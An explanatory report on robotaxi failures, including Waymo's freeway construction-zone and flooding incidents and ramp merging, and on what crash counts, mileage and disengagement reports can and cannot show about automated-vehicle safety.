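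On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The agency noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

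Waymo filed a new safety recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the federal filing as describing software "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the fault may again involve both recognition and response. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

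In May, Waymo had said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have made about 400,000 trips through these zones in the 40 days to 9 November, or one known entry into a closed lane per 36,000 trips. But Waymo's figure was not limited to freeways, so the failure rate on freeways was probably higher.

### Water of unknown depth

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might be unable to cross, slowed the car and kept driving. After this incident, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

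Standing water is hard for lidar to detect because a calm surface acts like a mirror at low angles. A beam from a sensor 2 metres above the road meets water 30 metres ahead at less than 4°. At that angle, about two thirds of the light reflects away from the car, and most of the rest enters the water. This leaves a hole in the point cloud, but wet asphalt can leave similar holes. Cameras have a related problem because a thin film of water and a deep pool can both reflect the sky.

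Neither sensor measures water depth directly, but a map of road heights can help. If the water's edge is at a point that the map shows as 50 cm above the bottom of a dip, the water at the bottom is about 50 cm deep, unless the flood has washed the road away. A human driver might also judge the depth by how far the water comes up the wheels of other cars.

In San Antonio, the software had detected that the water might be impassable, so the error was more likely in how the car responded, although a poor estimate of depth may have contributed.

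Waymo's interim fix used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It did not improve the cars' ability to judge water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirms that all the recalled vehicles had this update by 20 April, the day of the incident.

In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo then paused service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

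Cars in San Francisco did the opposite during a storm on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars blocked junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. Stopping short of water of unknown depth is sensible, but a careful driver would then turn round or pull aside. There is no public evidence that the changes made after San Antonio caused these stops.

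Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company paused it again the following Monday, before the next storms arrived. Pausing the service avoids both errors but leaves passengers without it.

### Joining a queue on an entrance ramp

A congested entrance requires several judgements in a row, and the hardest may come before any queue is visible. Suppose a ramp bends with a radius of 150 metres, and a wall runs 2 metres inside the path of the car's sensors. The wall limits their view along the ramp to about √(8 × 150 × 2) ≈ 49 metres, however good the sensors are. Under the earlier braking assumptions, the car can stop within that distance from about 82 km/h, or from about 64 km/h if rain reduces braking to 4 m/s². The planner therefore has to slow the car before the sensors can detect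 whether there is a queue.

When the last car comes into view, the software must classify it as queuing or parked. Suppose the cars in a queue move up every 15 seconds, rolling for 4 seconds and standing for 11. A 2-second observation will show no movement 60% of the time. If a queue and a row of parked cars were equally likely beforehand, seeing no movement lowers the chance of a queue only from 50% to 38%.

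Watching a stopped car for 12 seconds would show whether it is queuing or parked, but the system can judge sooner from the car's location. If queues are 100 times as common as parked cars on that ramp, the odds are still 60 to 1 in favour of a queue after the car has not moved for two seconds.

A car at the front of the queue needs a gap of about 6 seconds to join a lane moving at 50 km/h, if it starts from a standstill and accelerates at 2 m/s². Before it reaches 50 km/h, the car behind it in that lane gains 48 metres on it, or about 3.5 seconds of travel. The rest of the gap is a margin of 1.25 seconds in front and another 1.25 seconds behind.

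The other car's speed is hard to measure with a camera. If that car is travelling 2 m/s faster than estimated, it gains another 15 metres and uses up most of the 17-metre margin behind. In the example camera's image, a car 1.5 metres tall and 65 metres away is 46 pixels high. After half a second of approach, the estimated and actual speeds would produce heights that differ by less than one pixel, whereas radar measures the speed directly.

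How long the car waits depends heavily on its caution. If other cars pass at random at an average rate q, the average wait for a gap of t seconds is

(e^(qt) − 1 − qt) / q

The table assumes 1,800 cars an hour in the lane, or q = 0.5 per second.

| Gap required | Share of gaps long enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 13.5% | 9 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 5.0% | 32 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 1.8% | 99 seconds |
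| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 285 seconds |

Adding one second to each margin raises the required gap from 6 to 8 seconds and triples the wait. Cars in dense traffic are spaced more evenly than this formula assumes, which makes long gaps even rarer.

If no gap opens, the car has to wait until another driver makes room. If one driver in ten does so, and a car passes every two seconds, the average wait is about 20 seconds. But the software has to recognise the offer, which may be only a slight slowing, and accept it before the driver gives up. Human drivers often creep forward to show that they want to merge, and other drivers have little reason to help a car that waits motionless for a perfect gap.

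There is little evidence about how real automated cars handle crowded entrances. WOD-E2E has only about 68 on-ramp segments, and Dongchedi's ramp scene tested how cars responded to another car's bad merge. An NHTSA investigation of the robotaxi company Avride is more relevant. The Dallas Observer reports 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas from the beginning of December, all with a human monitor on board. Videos showed the cars moving into neighbouring lanes or vehicles, failing to slow behind other cars and hitting stationary objects. The agency wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as insufficient competence. Not all of the crashes happened during merges, so 16 is not a count of failures at ramps.

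Hesitation is harder to count because it seldom ends in a crash. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a statement that the reported unplanned stops by automated cars in San Francisco are probably a fraction of the total. Most of the reports concern late-night hours, when few people are around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. The reports were concentrated on downtown streets, junctions, and bus and cycle routes, so they provide little evidence about hesitation on freeway ramps.

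### How much of this is perception

Whether these incidents count as perception failures depends on what perception is supposed to do. Few of them clearly involve a perception fault if it only has to locate objects. But if it also has to establish which lanes are open, a car that locates every cone and still treats the closed lane as usable has made a perception error. Even under this wider definition, when a car drives into water that its software has flagged as possibly impassable, the fault is mainly in the choice of action.

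Driving systems have the same difficulty when police control traffic. On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway with a rolling roadblock. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. It had probably detected the patrol cars but not recognized that traffic was supposed to stay behind them. Riggs, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said that automated vehicles can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context".

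Some situations also require memory. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, then temporarily lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. While the officer was hidden, the car had to remember that the last instruction still applied, and a sharper camera would not have helped.

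### Maps, closure notices and remote staff

A map can mark a ramp as closed before a car's sensors could detect the sign. This should work best for planned roadworks, but in Phoenix the cars still drove into planned closures. Waymo's June remedy therefore included operational changes to better identify such zones. A closure notice is useful only if it reaches the company in time and identifies the right ramp, and if the crew closes the road as planned. Infobae points out that sudden changes to a road can make a detailed map conflict with what the sensors detect, and the software then has to determine which to rely on.

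Emergency closures leave less time. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, in California Insider, describes new rules that let emergency officials electronically order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Companies must also answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. A car at 105 km/h travels 3.5 km in two minutes and almost 900 metres in 30 seconds. These orders can keep later cars away from a crash, but a car already approaching it has to rely on its own software.

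A driverless truck that correctly recognises a closure may still be detoured onto a road its developer never prepared it for. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that officials may have to direct these trucks off the freeway onto roads outside their normal routes.

Remote staff can interpret some scenes that the software can't, but they need time. If an operator takes ten seconds to understand the video, a car at 105 km/h covers about 290 metres. Staff have more time when the car is stopped, but may still take a long time to solve the problem. During the San Francisco storm, at least five Waymo cars became stranded, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move one of them into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

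Human involvement does not guarantee a good decision. SFist reports that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over his car before it drove through the construction zone. The operator's view and instructions are not public. Waymo's June remedy made remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a freeway construction zone. Someone must still notice the problem, and a driving system that classifies a closed lane as open has no basis for requesting help.

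## What crash counts and mileage can show

Researchers need the number of failures and the distance driven to calculate how often driving systems mishandle a chain, a deer or a closed ramp. To judge that rate, they also need a figure for human drivers on similar roads, but even the human figures are uncertain for debris and animals.

### Human crashes with debris and animals

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), the source of the newest US figures, estimates that debris contributed to an average of about 53,000 police-reported crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year from 2018 to 2023. National crash databases don't identify debris, so the researchers read 901 Michigan police reports of crashes that might have involved it. They confirmed debris in about 72% of such crashes overall but only 29% of the fatal ones, and used these results to adjust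 national counts. The estimate includes lost cargo, tyres and dead animals, but excludes live animals and anything in a work zone.

The Foundation's page *Safety Impacts of Road Debris* gives its earlier estimate for 2011 to 2014 as up to 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year. The new study's injury and death figures are lower, but the earlier study reviewed only 132 reports, too few to show that debris is now less often involved in severe crashes.

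Crashes that happened after a driver tried to avoid an object made up only 11% of debris crashes but caused 49% of the deaths. So a car that detects a mattress and swerves can still cause a fatal crash. But swerves that prevent a crash don't appear in crash reports, so these figures cannot show whether swerving is more dangerous than driving on.

Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 53,000 crashes amount to about one per 60 million miles.

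Estimates for collisions with animals vary more. *How animal movement influences wildlife-vehicle collision risk* (Garcia de Figueiredo, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 59,000 injuries and 440 deaths a year in the United States. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites tens of thousands of injuries and close to 200 deaths. Both sets of figures come from earlier research. The second paper also cites an older estimate of one to two million collisions with large mammals a year, or one for every 1.6 to 3.2 million miles driven.

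Police records include only some collisions with wildlife. Over a decade, Montana's transport department counted 60,858 carcasses, while the state's highway patrol recorded 23,718 collisions. The counts also depend on reporting rules. In 2013, North Dakota began requiring reports only for crashes with injuries or deaths, and its annual count of wildlife collisions fell from 3,488 to 133.

Bello and colleagues tried to find wildlife collisions that police had reported but not labelled as such. They trained a separate model for each of four states, on 4.9 million crash records in total, after removing fields that revealed whether a crash involved wildlife. The models learned, for example, that a crash is more likely to involve an animal when a single car leaves a dark rural road away from a junction.

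To test the method, the researchers removed the wildlife label from half of Colorado's known wildlife collisions. The unlabeled collisions made up 1.91% of all crash records, and the model estimated 1.89%. It also flagged 86% of those collisions. But a model trained on three states and applied to Illinois estimated almost no wildlife collisions, although the recorded share was 5.3%. The method also cannot recover a collision that nobody reported, which probably accounts for much of Montana's gap.

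These figures are a poor baseline for robotaxis because they mostly drive in cities, where deer are less common. The best-known robotaxi collisions with animals involved a cat, a dog and a duck, which counts of large wild mammals leave out.

### What companies must report

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The order applies if the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The rules are much stricter for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), such as robotaxis, than for driver assistance.

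| Result of the crash | Robotaxi | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report for this reason alone |
| Less damage, but the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Monthly report | No report for this reason alone |

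The data therefore include a robotaxi scraping a gate but may omit an expensive collision between debris and a car using driver assistance. For example, if a Tesla using driver assistance hits a metal ramp and needs $20,000 in repairs, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash as long as no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

The order defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes damage, injury or death. It does not mention animals. A company could treat a pet as property, but it is less clear whether it must report a collision that kills a wild animal without damaging the car. The definition excludes entering a closed lane or stopping in floodwater, unless this leads to an impact.

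NHTSA's crash reporting form, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), lists the possible entries for what the car hit, including "Animal", "Pole / Tree" and "Other Fixed Object", but has no entry for loose debris. A company would probably file a collision with a mattress under "Other, see Narrative", so an analyst has to read the written accounts to count such crashes. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of those accounts confidential.

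The accounts are also hard to classify. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Jang used a language model to sort accounts of automated-vehicle crashes by type. Its classifications matched the form's coded fields 74% of the time. In 26 crashes, the damage locations indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how companies described the crashes.

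NHTSA analysts published a partial count in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), which covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 144 of them, a car or other light vehicle ran into something ahead and no other moving vehicle was involved. The analysts classified 111 of these as "stationary object" or "other", 21 as "pedestrian" or "animal", and 12 as "parked vehicle".

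These groups are too broad to measure failures with unusual objects. The 111 crashes could include collisions with posts, gates and lost cargo, and the 21 combine people and animals. The count also does not show whether the software detected what the vehicle hit.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Comparing crash rates requires mileage, which few companies publish. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers in the same four cities.

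By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles. At the four-city human rate, drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result.

The study left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Its results therefore don't cover the roads where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes, or the speeds at which a car must detect a toy from 96 metres away.

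Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers, which is the most relevant result for unusual objects. But human single-vehicle crashes also include drunk or sleepy drivers leaving the road. A robotaxi could avoid nearly all of those crashes and still be poor at detecting debris.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues on a Waymo team, divides crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven groups. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in intersection crashes between vehicles, and there were also significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes with reported injuries. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also used human benchmarks for surface streets, not freeways.

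Neither comparison gives a separate rate for animals or debris in its headline results. Injury rates would also leave out many relevant failures. No people were hurt in Waymo's 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, or when one of its cars killed a cat.

Injury comparisons are also skewed because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. In the more serious crashes he compared, someone was injured in 28% of driverless cases and 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap.

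Jang also compared the mix of crash types. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. A smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate, because it can result from more crashes of other kinds. For Waymo, the mileage-based comparison supports a lower rate of single-vehicle crashes, but no equivalent figure exists for most other companies.

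### What a record without incidents can show

A company with no incidents over N miles has not shown that its incident rate is zero. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability p of an incident and that miles are independent. The probability of no incidents in N miles is then (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

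e^(−pN) = 0.05, so pN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/N

In 2026, Tesla's vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to TechRadar. By the statistical rule of three, 380,000 miles without an incident cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as about one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

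Human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with an incident rate about twice the human crash rate. An average human driver would have a 21% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a reportable crash. This comparison is rough because Tesla did not define "notable", and a narrow definition can shorten a company's list of incidents.

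Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 700 times as many. If its cars had never had a particular kind of incident in that distance, the upper bound on the rate of that incident would be one per 90 million miles.

Even that distance is short for measuring debris crashes. At the national rate of one such police-reported crash per 60 million miles, human drivers would have about 4.5 in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as good as human drivers would have two or fewer about 17% of the time, so if Waymo had two, that would be weak evidence of a better record. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so the right baseline for city streets may be quite different.

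The rule also applies only if the cars and roads stay the same. If an update changes how the software responds to debris, miles driven before the update are weaker evidence about the current version. Miles driven in dry Phoenix are similarly weak evidence about how the cars drive in snow.

### How a good average can hide a rare failure

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 1.28 crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic, and its cars also crash every time they encounter one particular scene, which occurs once per 5 million miles. Those extra crashes add 0.2 per million miles and raise the total to 1.48, which is still 64% below the human rate of 4.06. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would crash at that scene about 54 times.

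A car can have a low overall crash rate and still fail every time it meets one rare kind of scene. The overall rate is still good evidence of the total crash risk on the roads it covers, because it includes the rare crashes. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver may reasonably care most about that total risk. An engineer also needs to know how many times the car met each kind of scene, including the times it passed safely. If a fleet has met a scene 30 times without failing, its failure rate there could still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

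Repeated failures are more likely when all the cars run identical software. Suppose 100 human drivers reach a confusing ramp closure, and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it. On average one does, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If 100 robotaxis run the same software and see the closure the same way, there might instead be a 1% chance that all of them drive in, so the average is still one but the failures happen together. Waymo's closure failures in spring 2026 clustered this way.

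Real cars arrive at different times and see a scene from different angles, so their results are only partly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two results, n passes through a scene provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent passes. With ρ at 0.5, 100 passes are worth only about two. Waymo's 10,000 construction-zone trips a day are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests if many cars pass the same zones. Driving through new zones would add more information than repeating familiar ones.

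Because the cars share software, a company can also correct a fault in all of them with one update, whereas human drivers don't all learn from one driver's mistake. But an update can introduce a new fault across the fleet. Companies can limit this risk by installing the update on a few cars first, though those cars may not encounter the rare scene that triggers the fault before the rest of the fleet is updated.

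### Disengagement reports

Test drivers often prevent crashes by taking over, so crash counts miss many of the software's mistakes. California's DMV has collected annual reports of disengagements from companies testing automated cars. It defines a disengagement as switching off the automation because the system detects a failure, because a test driver must take control for safety, or, in a driverless car, because safety requires it.

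Some of the reports list perception as a cause. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, attributed 119 of 341 disengagements (35%) to a "perception discrepancy" in its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. This was the largest category. It does not separate missed objects from false alarms, and the figures describe software that is more than a decade old.

Disengagement counts are hard to compare across companies because a disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the car. If two companies have identical software, the one that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements. Companies also have to judge whether safety required a takeover, and they describe causes in their own words. One might attribute braking for a plastic bag to perception, while another attributes it to planning.

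Disengagement rates depend partly on where a company tests. A company testing on quiet suburban streets may report fewer disengagements per mile than one testing around roadworks, even if its software is worse. A single company's rate can also fall because it chose easier routes or because its test drivers waited longer before taking over. Disengagement reports cover driverless testing but not deployed commercial service.
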